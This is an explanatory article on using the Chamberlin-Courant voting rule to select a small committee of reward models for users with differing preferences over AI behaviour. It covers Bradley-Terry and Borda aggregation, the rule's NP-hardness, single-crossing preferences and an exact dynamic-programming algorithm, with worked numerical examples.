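# Choosing a small committee of reward models with the Chamberlin-Courant rule: when it can be computed exactly, and whether human preferences over AI behaviour allow it

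## Reward models, disagreement between users, and the idea of a committee

A reward model is a learned function that scores an AI system's responses by how desirable they are. Chatbot developers train reward models on people's judgments, then adjust the chatbot to produce responses that score highly. This procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), usually produces one reward model and one chatbot for everybody. But people disagree about how an AI should behave, so a developer could instead keep a small set of reward models, chosen so that each user finds at least one that suits them. The Chamberlin-Courant rule is a way to choose such a set. It comes from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into a collective decision. The rule is easy to state, but computing which set it selects is very hard in general.

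### From comparisons to behaviour

RLHF relies on comparisons because people are much better at recognising a good response than at writing down what makes it good. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. As Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain, developers then usually fit a Bradley-Terry model, which turns a difference between two scores into a probability. If r(y) is the score of response y, the chance that an annotator prefers y to another response z is

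σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of one point gives the higher-scoring response about a 73% chance, and a gap of three points gives it about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. The trained model can then score responses that no annotator has seen.

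The next stage tunes a policy, which is a model's rule for producing responses to prompts. Tuning maximises the average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the original model. The penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new distribution of responses has moved from the old one. In the ideal case, the new probability of each response is its old probability multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is the response's reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

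β is small in practice, so modest gaps in reward become large gaps in behaviour. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, put typical values between 0.01 and 0.1. Suppose 80% of raters prefer one response and 20% prefer another, and the original model produces the two equally often. With β at 0.1, the tuned policy produces the majority's response 99.9999% of the time, because tuning raises the raters' four-to-one odds to the tenth power, or about a million to one.

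### What one reward model does with disagreement

A Bradley-Terry reward model gives each response one score, regardless of who is judging, so it treats disagreement between users as noise around a shared opinion. In an example from *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026), one user wants a formal reply and another wants a casual one. The fitted scores for the two replies are nearly equal, and neither user gets what they asked for.

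Uneven splits do more damage. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. Poorer students lose information they need to afford college, in exchange for a small gain in convenience for the majority.

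A developer also can't rely on a reward model's scores to show that people disagreed. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that the gap between two responses' scores was similar whether annotators agreed or were divided, even when the model was trained on every annotator's label. Policy tuning therefore pushes just as hard towards the higher-scoring response when people disagree about which is better.

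This merging follows the Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century. The Borda score of a response is the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved for RLHF that Bradley-Terry training ranks responses in the order of their Borda scores, a result with roots in Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournaments. At the best fit, the derivative of the training loss with respect to each response's reward is zero, which means that the average win rate the model predicts for a response equals its real average win rate, or Borda score. The predicted win rate rises with the reward, so a response with a higher Borda score always gets a higher reward.

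Suppose a user asks for feedback on a short story, and annotators rank four possible responses: a blunt critique, warm encouragement, a polite mixed review and a bare plot summary. Half the annotators rank the critique first, and the other half rank the encouragement first. Each half ranks the mixed review second, the plot summary third, and the other half's favourite last.

| Response | Rank in the blunt half | Rank in the warm half | Borda score |
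|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt critique | 1 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Warm encouragement | 4 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Mixed review | 2 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Plot summary | 3 | 3 | 0.33 |

The mixed review scores highest although it is nobody's favourite. It ties with each of the two loved responses, which also tie with each other, but everyone prefers it to the plot summary, while each loved response beats the summary only half the time. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these preferences gives the mixed review a lead of about 0.53 points over either favourite. Even with this small lead, if the original model produced all four responses equally often, a model tuned with β at 0.1 would produce the mixed review about 99% of the time.

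Two features of the example carry over to real training. First, the outcome depends on which alternatives are in the comparison set. Without the plot summary, which nobody wanted, the other three responses would tie. Second, the compromise is reasonable if there can only be one model, because Borda scoring tends to pick a response that no group strongly objects to. With two models, however, both halves could have had their favourite.

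The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give every response its own score. Real reward models score all responses through shared parameters, and the survey by Halpern and colleagues describes cases where this restriction makes a model rank a response above one that every annotator preferred to it. Borda scoring is therefore an idealisation of what training does, and real training can be worse. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) tunes a policy from comparisons without a separate reward model, but *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that with enough data it also orders responses by Borda score, measured by how much tuning raises each response's probability.

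### One model, one per user, or a few

Research on pluralistic alignment holds that an AI system should reflect disagreement, which ordinary training averages away. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguished three aims. An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers, a steerable model faithfully adopts a requested perspective, and a distributional model gives each answer as often as a given population would. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, warn that personalising responses to an individual, even when it predicts that person's tastes well, does not show that a system represents the disagreement in a population. A small set of models, from which each user gets the one that suits them best, is closest to the steerable aim, though choosing which models to keep is a decision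 about the population.

Keeping a single compromise model costs the developer least, since it needs only one training run and one round of testing, and it pools every annotator's judgments. Some methods make the compromise less one-sided. Slocum and colleagues, for example, alter the penalty in policy tuning so that a response preferred by 20% of raters can keep roughly a 20% share of the output. But a user in that minority still gets the response they prefer only about one time in five.

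At the other extreme, each user could have their own model. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Many Preferences, Few Policies* that it is expensive to train, store and serve many separately tuned policies, and to evaluate each one through human review and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour). Methods that infer what each user wants also need preference data from that user, which may be noisy and go out of date. To need less data from each user, most personalised reward models learn a few scoring directions shared by all users and estimate only how much weight each user puts on them.

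It is unclear how well even this economical version works. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) split each user's reward into a part shared by the population and a personal part. They fitted both parts to two large datasets that record who made each judgment, PRISM, with 1,500 participants from 75 countries, and Community Alignment, from which they took 200 users with a median of 225 comparisons each. The personal part gave no reliable gain on either dataset. On Community Alignment, deleting it changed accuracy on unseen comparisons by less than 0.1 percentage points. For new users, fitting a personal part to 5, 10, 25 or 50 comparisons never beat using the shared part alone, and with 5 it did worse by about 1.2 points.

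The method can find personal preferences when they exist, since on synthetic users with planted tastes, a user's own direction beat another user's by 40 points. That makes the null result hard to dismiss, although real preferences may be weaker than the planted ones or take a form the method cannot represent. *P-GenRM* (2026) reports a result more favourable to personalisation. On data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, a different kind of personalised reward model reached about 60% accuracy with one preference pair per user and about 73% with three. Those figures do not include a pooled model for comparison, so they show that a few more pairs per user help this system, but not that a personalised model beats a shared one.

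Sharing a few models among all users is a compromise between one model for everyone and one for each person. Training and testing costs grow with the number of models, not the number of users, and each model can learn from many people's judgments. A user only has to give enough information to pick one of the few models, or can try them and choose. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, argue for small sets on both practical and ethical grounds. Their ethical concern is that tailoring a model to each person risks reinforcing their biases and creating echo chambers. They also prove that a small set can closely match a population's disagreements. The number of reward models needed grows only in proportion to 1/ε, however many annotators there are, where ε is the average squared difference between the share of reward models and the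 share of annotators preferring each response.

If a developer builds the set by sorting annotators into demographic groups, people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, and very fine groups have too little data. The null result from Eldagla and colleagues is also a difficulty for small sets, not just for full personalisation, because there is little to gain from training several models on a dataset if the dataset has no recoverable differences between users.

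### Choosing the committee

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a set of policies trained for different types of user as a "committee" of behaviours, and the word fits the voting theory well. The voters are the users or annotators whose preferences count, the candidates are the reward models or policies that a developer could keep, and the committee is the k candidates the developer does keep. The Chamberlin-Courant rule measures each voter's satisfaction by the committee member they like best, and picks the committee with the highest total.

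A candidate's value depends on which others are on the committee, so choosing the k candidates with the best individual scores may not give the best committee. In the story example, suppose each response stands for a model that reliably produces it. The mixed reviewer has the highest Borda score, but the best committee of two is the blunt critic and the warm encourager, which together give every voter their first choice. In principle, then, the developer has to compare whole committees. With 100 candidates, there are 161,700 committees of three, which a computer can check quickly, but about 17 trillion committees of ten.

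Computer scientists call an algorithm fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. If the time grows with the cube of the input size, doubling the input multiplies the time by eight. If the time grows like two to the power of the input size, adding one item doubles it, and inputs of a few hundred items are out of reach. The class P contains the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve, and NP contains those for which such an algorithm can check a proposed solution. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying every possible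 group of 300.

Finding the best committee under the Chamberlin-Courant rule is NP-hard in general, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. No algorithm can therefore solve every instance in polynomial time unless P equals NP. Most researchers believe the two classes differ, but the question was still open when Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported on it on 3 December 2026. The AI-written proofs that Anthropic and OpenAI released in November 2026 settled only an algebraic relative of the question.

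NP-hardness describes only the worst inputs. Fortnow points out that even if P and NP differ, existing software could still solve the cases people care about. Some inputs also have a structure that an algorithm can exploit. For committees, the most useful structure is single-crossing preferences, which means the voters can be placed in a line so that, for any two candidates, everyone up to some point prefers one and everyone beyond it prefers the other. When preferences are single-crossing, a polynomial-time algorithm finds the best committee exactly. Users who differ only in how blunt they like their feedback might have such preferences, but users who also differ over caution, politics and length of reply might not. Can a developer compute the best small committee for its actual users, and do people's preferences over AI behaviour have the structure that makes this easy?

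## How the Chamberlin-Courant rule scores a set of reward models

In *Representative Deliberations and Representative Decisions* (1983), Chamberlin and Courant designed their rule to elect an assembly whose debates and decisions would both reflect the range of opinion among voters. Each voter's representative is the member they rank highest, so one member may represent far more voters than another. Chamberlin and Courant therefore suggested giving members votes in proportion to the number of people they represent, as Betzler, Slinko and Uhlmann recount in *On the Computation of Fully Proportional Representation* (2013). A developer who keeps several reward models can drop this weighting, because there is no assembly vote to weight.

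### The definition

Write s(v, c) for voter v's satisfaction with candidate c. A committee W earns from each voter that voter's satisfaction with their favourite member, and its score is the sum:

score(W) = Σᵥ max { s(v, c) : c ∈ W }.

The rule picks the highest-scoring committee of k candidates. If several tie, it picks all of them. Adding a candidate to a committee never lowers the score, since no voter's best option gets worse.

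In the original version, a voter's satisfaction with a candidate depends on the candidate's rank. With m candidates, the voter's favourite gets m − 1 points, the next gets m − 2, and so on down to zero, as in the Borda count. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) allows any list of points that never increases down the ranking. Voters can also approve or disapprove of each candidate, which gives a satisfaction of 1 for approval and 0 for disapproval.

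Much of the literature on algorithms works with misrepresentation instead. Constantinescu and Elkind (2021), in *Proportional Representation under Single-Crossing Preferences Revisited*, write ρ(v, c) for how badly candidate c represents voter v, and minimise

Σᵥ min { ρ(v, c) : c ∈ W }.

The function ρ only has to be consistent with the rankings, meaning that if v prefers c to c′, then ρ(v, c) is no larger than ρ(v, c′). Different voters can have different numbers for the same rank, so the definition covers scores from a reward model as well as points from a ballot. If ρ is a fixed number minus s, both forms give the same committees.

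### Five users and four models

Suppose a developer has scored four candidate models from 0 to 10 on helpfulness and harmlessness. Model A refuses anything remotely risky and scores (0, 10). B scores (5, 8), C scores (8, 5), and D, which will help with anything, scores (10, 0). Five users accept these scores but disagree about how much each value matters. Each user puts weight t on helpfulness and 1 − t on harmlessness, and their satisfaction with a model is the weighted average of its two scores. The user with t = 0.4, for example, gets 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 8 = 6.8 from B.

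| Weight on helpfulness (t) | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 7.4 | 5.6 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 6 | 6.8 | 6.2 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 5.6 | 7.4 | 8 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 26 | 32.8 | 32.2 | 24 |

If the developer can keep only one model, B is best, just ahead of C. The next table gives each pair's score, the satisfaction of its worst-off user, and the score it would get from ranks (3 points for a first choice, 0 for a last).

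| Pair | Score | Worst-off user | Score from ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 35.4 | 5 | 11 |
| A and C | 39.6 | 6.2 | 12 |
| A and D | 42 | 6 | 13 |
| B and C | 37.6 | 6.8 | 11 |
| B and D | 40.2 | 6.8 | 13 |
| C and D | 34.8 | 5 | 10 |

The best pair is A and D, the two models with the lowest individual totals, and it excludes the best single model. Four of the five users get their favourite. The user at t = 0.4 gets 6 from A, their third choice. A developer who had already released B and wanted to add the best second model would choose D, for a score of 40.2. With three models, A, B and D give all five users their favourites, for a score of 42.8. Going from one model to two raises the best possible score by 9.2 points, and adding a third raises it by only 0.8.

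With ranks, the reversal can be sharper than in the story example. Faliszewski, Slinko and colleagues (2018) give a case with eight voters and eight candidates in *Multiwinner Analogues of Plurality Rule*. The two candidates with the highest Borda scores, 35 each, earn 40 points as a pair under the Chamberlin-Courant rule. The winning pair earns 46, although its members have Borda scores of only 23 each and only one candidate has a lower score.

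The choice of annotators affects which committee wins. Replacing A with B in the best pair lowers the combined score of the two most cautious users by 2.6 points and raises the score of the user at t = 0.4 by 0.8. If the sample contained four users at t = 0.4 instead of one, B and D would win. A developer whose annotators differ from its users should therefore weight the annotators to match.

The score also assumes that every user gets the right member. If each user had a 20% chance of getting the wrong one, the expected total for A and D would fall from 42 to 35.2, because the wrong model is nearly useless to most of these users. The total for B and C would fall only from 37.6 to about 35.6, making them the best pair. Some deployments don't match users to models at all. The survey by Halpern and colleagues describes sampling from the mixture, which keeps responses varied over repeated use.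 If each request went to A or D at random, the five users' total would average 25 points, compared with 32.5 for B and C. The Chamberlin-Courant rule suits a developer who can let users choose or can predict their choice well.

### Judging a committee by its worst-off user

An alternative version of the rule ignores the total and maximises the satisfaction of whoever is worst off:

minᵥ max { s(v, c) : c ∈ W }.

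Betzler and colleagues trace the two versions to two views of welfare. The economist John Harsanyi added up everyone's welfare, while the philosopher John Rawls judged a society by its least advantaged members. The two versions disagree in the five-user example. A and D leave the user at t = 0.4 with 6, whereas B with either C or D gives every user at least 6.8. Breaking the tie by total would favour B and D.

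This version appeals to a developer who worries about failing a minority completely, but it lets a single user control the outcome. If we add a sixth user who gets 3 from every model, all six pairs tie at 3, however well or badly they serve the other five users. A sample of thousands will probably include someone whom no candidate suits, or whose preferences the developer has measured badly.

### Where the satisfaction table comes from

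In an election, voters supply the numbers through their ballots. Chatbot users have not ranked the developer's reward models and could hardly do so. The developer therefore has to build the table from other evidence.

When the candidates are reward models, a natural entry is agreement, the share of a user's comparisons on which the model scores the user's preferred response higher. The comparisons have to be ones that no candidate has trained on, because agreement on training data can greatly overstate agreement on held-out data. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) proposed a personalised reward model, which Eldagla and colleagues fitted to the Community Alignment dataset. It agreed with 99.5% of its training comparisons but about 61% of held-out ones, compared with 64% for the general-purpose reward model that supplied its inputs.

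Held-out data can also mislead. The code released with LoRe stored each preferred response as plain text and each rejected one as a Python list, which added stray brackets and quotation marks to the rejected responses. A model could identify the preferred response from this punctuation, and held-out agreement was about 98%. It fell to about 59% when Eldagla and colleagues formatted both responses the same way. A candidate that learned such an artefact would look nearly perfect for every user, so the table would not show their disagreements.

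Most users also supply too few comparisons for a precise entry. In the PRISM dataset, Eldagla and colleagues had a median of 15 held-out comparisons per user. If a model agrees with a user 65% of the time, 15 comparisons measure that with a standard error of about 12 percentage points. The Chamberlin-Courant rule then biases the result upward, because it counts only each user's highest-scoring member, and that member's score is partly due to chance. Suppose two models each agree with a user 65% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The higher of their two measured scores will average about 72%, so a second model that adds nothing seems to add 7 points. A developer can remove this bias by using half of each user's comparisons to match the user with a member and the other half to score the match.

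The highest possible agreement also differs between users. No model can always agree with someone who would answer differently if asked again, and every model agrees about half the time with someone who clicks at random. Under the worst-off version, such a person would keep every committee's score low, even though no committee could serve them better.

When the candidates are policies, users can rate their outputs directly, which gives the best evidence but is the most expensive option. With 1,000 users, 20 policies and 30 prompts, a full table needs 600,000 ratings, and each new policy adds 30,000 more. Existing datasets can't fill the table because their annotators are no longer available to judge new responses, as Bose and colleagues point out. Researchers often use another language model as the judge instead, but these judges usually learn from pooled comparisons and so undervalue the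 minority tastes that a committee is meant to represent.

Both kinds of table average over prompts, which can hide how a policy's score varies between topics. Suppose a user asks about code half the time and health the other half. For this user, policy P scores 10 on code and 2 on health, Q scores 2 and 10, and R scores 7 on both. R has the best average, 7 against 6 for the others, but if code made up 80% of the user's prompts, P would lead with 8.4. The mix of prompts in the table should therefore match the mix in use. If the developer can send one person's prompts to different models, it makes sense to count that person as two voters, one for code and one for health, and a committee of P and Q then gives each voter a 10.

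### Filling the gaps with personal reward models

A personal reward model can estimate the ratings that a user never gave. In LoRe, the scoring directions that all users share are reward functions R₁ to R_K, together called the basis. User v's reward for response y to prompt x is a weighted sum,

r(v, x, y) = w₁R₁(x, y) + … + w_K R_K(x, y),

where the weights w₁ to w_K belong to that user. Bose and colleagues took the idea from collaborative ranking, the technique behind many recommendation systems. Picture a huge table of users against responses, nearly all of it blank. If people's tastes vary along only a few dimensions, a few comparisons per person are enough to locate them, and the shared basis then fills in the rest of their row. For a new user, the basis stays fixed and only the weights need fitting. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025), which builds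 on the same idea, does this by logistic regression on a few dozen pairs.

To calculate a user's satisfaction with a policy, the developer runs the policy on a set of prompts and averages the user's estimated reward for its responses. Each reward is a weighted sum of K basis functions, so the average is the same weighted sum of the policy's average scores on those functions. Once the developer has these K scores, they can calculate any user's satisfaction from that user's K weights, even if the user has never seen the policy's output. In the five-user example, the basis functions are helpfulness and harmlessness. The experiments by Kim and colleagues use between two and 19 reward dimensions.

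In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) tested how accurate the filled-in entries are, using simulated annotators who weighed six moral concerns, such as care, loyalty and purity. The reward models fitted to these annotators ordered 86% to 91% of response pairs the same way as the annotators' true reward models. This setting was favourable because the annotators' tastes really were weighted sums and Freedman supplied the correct basis. Eldagla and colleagues had to learn the basis as well. Their method matched only about half of their simulated users with the right set of tastes, even though it predicted the users' choices well. On real data, its personal weights did not reliably improve accuracy. A table built from weights like these may have nearly identical rows, and if all the rows are identical, the best committee is no better than the best single candidate.

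It also matters which weights are allowed. In LoRe, as in the five-user example, the weights must be non-negative and sum to one. With a single basis function, every user then has the same reward, so the model cannot represent one user disliking what another likes. In a simulation where users often wanted opposite things, Eldagla and colleagues found that LoRe with one basis function did no better than chance, at 51%. Their own method, which allows negative weights, reached 89%. Freedman also allows negative weights.

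### Ranks, scores and comparing users

A developer with numerical satisfaction scores can use them as they are or keep only the rankings. Using rankings avoids having to judge whether one person's 8 means the same as another's, but awarding points for ranks assumes that each step down the ranking lowers every user's satisfaction by the same amount. In the example, moving from A to B lowers satisfaction by 2 points for the user at t = 0 and by only 0.6 for the user at t = 0.2, yet both changes count as one step in the rankings. When points are awarded by rank, the committee of A and D ties with the committee of B and D at 13 points.

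Ranks are also sensitive to near-duplicates, which a pool of reward models from similar training runs is likely to contain. Suppose we add a model B′ that scores (4.9, 7.9), slightly worse than B on both values. No user would choose it over B, but it falls between B and A in the ranking of the user at t = 0.4, so the gap between B and A for that user grows by one point. B and D then win by 18 to 17. With numerical scores, A and D still win by the same margin as before.

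Adding numerical scores across users requires a common unit, which comparison data don't provide. Freedman notes that multiplying all of a user's weights by ten leaves their ranking of the candidates unchanged, but makes the fitted model predict their choices with more confidence. If the fit doesn't limit the size of the weights, people who answer consistently end up with larger weights and would count for more in the total. Multiplying only the scores of the user at t = 0.4 by more than 3.25 would change the result to B and D.

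Making each user's weights sum to one removes that advantage. We could instead rescale each user's scores so that their favourite candidate gets 1 and their least favourite gets 0, which leaves A and D ahead by 4.71 to 4.70. The two remedies rest on different views of what it means to count users equally, and choosing between them is an ethical decision that more data would not settle.

The worst-off version also requires the users' scales to share a zero point. A Bradley-Terry model learns only the differences between responses, so each user's zero point is arbitrary. Adding a constant to one user's row raises every committee's total equally, so the sum version still picks the same committee, but the worst-off version may pick a different one. Suppose the developer measures how far each user falls short of their own favourite among the four models. The largest shortfall under A and D is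 0.8, while every other pair leaves at least one user 2 or more points short. A and D is now the best pair for the worst-off user, although on the original scale it scored lower than B with C and B with D.

Approval ballots are simpler but coarse. If users approve of every model that gives them at least 6, four of the six pairs give every user at least one model they approve of. If the threshold is 6.5, only B with C and B with D do.

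### How hard the best committee is to find

Finding the best committee is NP-hard even with approvals. Procaccia, Rosenschein and Zohar (2008) proved this in *On the complexity of achieving proportional representation* by a reduction from exact cover by 3-sets, which was already known to be NP-hard. Given a set of points and a list of triples of those points, that problem is to decide whether some of the triples cover every point exactly once.

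This becomes a committee problem if each point is a user and each triple is a model that exactly the three users in it approve of. With 300 users, the question is whether some committee of 100 models includes an approved model for everyone. Since 100 models have at most 300 supporters in total, no two members of such a committee can share a supporter, so their triples form an exact cover. An algorithm that always found the best committee quickly would therefore solve exact cover quickly too. The same construction works for the worst-off version, because the worst-off user has an approved model exactly when everyone does.

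Finding the best committee is also NP-hard with Borda scores, which assign points by rank and are the version Chamberlin and Courant proposed. *Budgeted Social Choice* (Lu and Boutilier, 2011) proved this while studying how to recommend a limited number of options to a population. With arbitrary numerical scores, the problem closely resembles the k-median problem from logistics, as Procaccia and colleagues observe. In the k-median problem, a company chooses k sites for its facilities to minimise the total distance customers travel to their nearest one. Here, reward models take the place of facilities, and misrepresentation takes the place of distance.

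These proofs let the committee grow with the number of users and candidates. Procaccia and colleagues point out that for a fixed committee size k, checking every committee takes polynomial time, since m candidates form at most mᵏ committees. With 1,000 users, 100 candidates and a computer that looks up a billion table entries a second, checking every committee of three takes about half a second, but checking every committee of ten takes about five and a half years. Betzler and colleagues found strong evidence that the exponent in the running time has to grow with k in any exact algorithm for the general problem, for both the sum and worst-off versions. The search is also manageable when there are few candidates, since twenty models form only about a million committees of all sizes, however many users there are.

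The hard instances in the proof by Procaccia and colleagues rely on models whose supporters overlap in arbitrary ways. In the example, by contrast, the five users can be ordered by how much they care about helpfulness. A serves the three who care least and D serves the two who care most, and an algorithm can exploit this division into neighbouring blocks.

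## Why single-crossing preferences make the best committee easy to compute

The five users are ordered from the one who cares least about helpfulness to the one who cares most. Along this order, each pair of models switches places exactly once, when the more helpful model moves above the more cautious one. B and C both move above A between the second and third users, and the other four pairs switch between the third and fourth.

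This is the single-crossing condition: each pair of candidates swaps order at most once along the line of voters. If two voters prefer a to b, no voter between them prefers b to a. The example meets this condition because each model's satisfaction is a straight line when plotted against t, and two different straight lines meet at most once. *Best-of-Both Worlds Proportionality in Structured Committee Elections* (2026) gives a definition that allows for tied satisfaction scores. For each pair, the voters who score a at least as high as b must form an unbroken stretch of the line of voters, and so must those who score b at least as high as a.

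The idea of single-crossing preferences comes from economics and goes back to James Mirrlees's 1971 work on income tax. Elkind and colleagues explain that if one voter prefers a higher tax rate to a lower one, voters with lower incomes should prefer it too, because they gain more from redistribution. The voters can then be ordered by income.

### A line of voters or a line of candidates

Single-peaked preferences put the candidates in a line instead. Each voter has a favourite and likes the candidates on each side of it less the further away they are. The example has this structure too, with the models in the order A, B, C, D. Single-crossing preferences are also single-peaked if every candidate is some voter's favourite, but in general neither condition implies the other.

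Suppose four models differ only in the length of their replies: a sentence, a paragraph, a page or ten pages. Four users all prefer the two middle lengths to the two extremes. Two of them like a paragraph best and two like a page best. Within each pair, one user prefers a sentence to ten pages and the other prefers the reverse. These preferences are single-peaked on length, but they are not single-crossing. If they were, we could arrange the users in a line so that the two who like a paragraph best filled one half, and the two who prefer a sentence to ten pages also filled one half. This is impossible because the two groups have exactly one user in common, while two halves of a line share either both users or neither.

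Conversely, preferences can be single-crossing without being single-peaked. For example, three users might rank three models abc, cab and cba. Each pair of models swaps order once between the first user and the third, so the preferences are single-crossing. They are not single-peaked, because each model comes last for some user, whereas with single-peaked preferences nobody ranks the middle of three models last.

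When there are many candidates, the single-crossing condition is much more restrictive than the single-peaked condition. Each time the ranking changes from one voter to the next, at least one pair of candidates swaps and never swaps back, so m candidates allow at most m(m − 1)/2 + 1 different rankings. A single-peaked profile can contain up to 2^(m−1). With 20 models, the limits are 191 rankings for single-crossing profiles and 524,288 for single-peaked ones. A thousand users can therefore have single-crossing preferences over 20 models only if many of them share their entire ranking with other users.

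### Each model serves an unbroken block of users

In any committee, if each user is assigned to the member they rank highest, each member's users form an unbroken block of the line. Skowron, Faliszewski and colleagues (2018) proved this in *The Complexity of Fully Proportional Representation for Single-Crossing Electorates*. If member a got two users and someone between them went to member b, the outer two would prefer a to b and the middle one would prefer b to a. The pair would then swap twice along the line, which single-crossing rules out.

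The argument applies to any committee, good or bad. In the example, A and B divide the line after the second user, while A and D divide it after the third. If two members tie for some user, an assignment with the lowest possible misrepresentation may still contain gaps. Constantinescu and Elkind remove these gaps by using the rankings to break ties and assigning each user to the member they rank highest, which never increases misrepresentation.

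The blocks also follow the order in which the first voter on the line ranks the committee members. Suppose the first voter prefers b to a, but a's block comes before b's. Then the pair swaps once by the time we reach a voter in a's block who prefers a, and again by the time we reach a voter in b's block who prefers b. Single-crossing preferences allow only one swap. In the example, the first user's ranking is A, B, C, D, so A gets the left-hand block of any committee that includes it.

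The lemma depends on every user getting their favourite committee member. A developer with limited capacity might want each model to serve about the same number of people, as Monroe's rule requires. Some users then have to accept a member they like less, so the proof no longer applies. Skowron and colleagues showed that finding the best committee under Monroe's rule is NP-hard with Borda scores, even when preferences are single-crossing.

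Single-peaked preferences don't guarantee blocks either, even if we order the voters by their favourite candidates. Skowron and colleagues describe four voters whose favourites are a, b, c and d, in that order along the line, with many more candidates beyond a and beyond d. The best pair is a and d, but a serves the first and third voters while d serves the second and fourth. If we required blocks, at least one voter would get a member they rank below all the extra candidates at one end of the line.

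Single-peaked preferences also make the problem easy, but for a different reason. The algorithm of Betzler and colleagues builds the committee from left to right along the line of candidates. A new member can take voters only from the member immediately to its left, because a voter matched with a member further left prefers that member to the one in between, and so likes the new one even less. The algorithm therefore only has to keep track of the latest member, and it takes about nm² steps for n voters and m candidates.

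### Turning blocks into an algorithm

With single-crossing preferences, the developer must choose where to cut the line of users and which model to give each block. There are about 2.6 × 10²¹ ways to cut a line of 1,000 users into ten blocks, too many to try one by one. Dynamic programming avoids trying them all by solving the problem for short stretches of the line, storing the answers and using them to solve longer stretches.

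Constantinescu and Elkind number the voters from 1 to n along the line and the candidates from 1 to m in the first voter's order of preference. Their algorithm fills in two tables, working back from the last voter:

- dp₁[i, ℓ, c] is the lowest total misrepresentation of voters i to n with ℓ members, all from candidates c to m, when candidate c serves voter i.
- dp₀[i, ℓ, c] is the same, except that any of the ℓ members may serve voter i.

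The entries follow from two equations:

dp₁[i, ℓ, c] = ρ(i, c) + min { dp₁[i+1, ℓ, c], dp₀[i+1, ℓ−1, c+1] }

dp₀[i, ℓ, c] = min { dp₁[i, ℓ, c], dp₀[i, ℓ, c+1] }

In the first equation, ρ(i, c) is voter i's misrepresentation by candidate c, and the minimum covers two cases. Either c's block continues to voter i + 1, or it ends and the other ℓ − 1 members serve everyone from voter i + 1 onwards. If the block ends, the later members can only come from candidates c + 1 to m, because the blocks follow the first voter's ranking. In the second equation, either c serves voter i, or the algorithm skips c and considers the candidates after it.

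For the last voter, dp₁[n, 1, c] is ρ(n, c). Impossible entries, such as two blocks for one voter, are set to infinity. The lowest misrepresentation for the whole line is the smallest value of dp₀[1, ℓ, 1] over ℓ ≤ k. To recover the committee, the developer traces back which option gave the minimum at each step.

The table shows dp₁ for the five users and k = 2, with misrepresentation set to 10 minus satisfaction. Each row covers the stretch from one user to the end of the line, and each column gives the number of committee members and the model that serves the first user in that stretch.

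| Stretch starts at | 1 member, A | 1 member, B | 1 member, C | 1 member, D | 2 members, A first | 2 members, B first | 2 members, C first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t = 1 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 0 | – | – | – |
| t = 0.8 | 18 | 9.4 | 4.6 | 2 | 8 | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| t = 0.4 | 22 | 12.6 | 8.4 | 8 | 6 | 5.2 | 5.8 |
| t = 0.2 | 24 | 15.2 | 12.8 | 16 | 8 | 7.8 | 10.2 |
| t = 0 | 24 | 17.2 | 17.8 | 26 | 8 | 9.8 | 15.2 |

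In the entry for t = 0.4 with two members and A first, the user's misrepresentation by A is 4. Extending A's block to the next user would add at least 8, while ending it and giving the last two users to D adds only 2, so the entry is 6. At t = 0.2 and t = 0, extending A's block adds less misrepresentation than ending it, and the total comes to 8. The first three users therefore go to A and the last two to D. A misrepresentation of 8 across five users is a satisfaction of 42, the same answer as comparing all six pairs.

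The algorithm has to keep an entry for every model, not just the best one so far, because choosing the best one early can lead to a worse committee. For the last four users alone, starting with B is slightly better than starting with A (7.8 versus 8), but choosing B at that point would lead to the committee of B and D, at 9.8.

Each table has at most nmk entries, and each entry takes a fixed number of operations, so the running time is O(nmk), meaning it grows no faster than a constant times nmk. The earlier algorithm by Skowron and colleagues used one table and, for each entry, tried every possible starting point for the last block. This added a factor of n, for a total of O(n²mk). Constantinescu and Elkind avoid this search because dp₁ records which candidate serves the current voter, so a block can grow one voter at a time.

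With 1,000 users, 100 candidates and a committee of ten, nmk is one million and n²mk is one billion. A computer that does a billion operations a second takes a few milliseconds for nmk operations and seconds for n²mk, but would take years to check every committee.

### A committee as a path through the line

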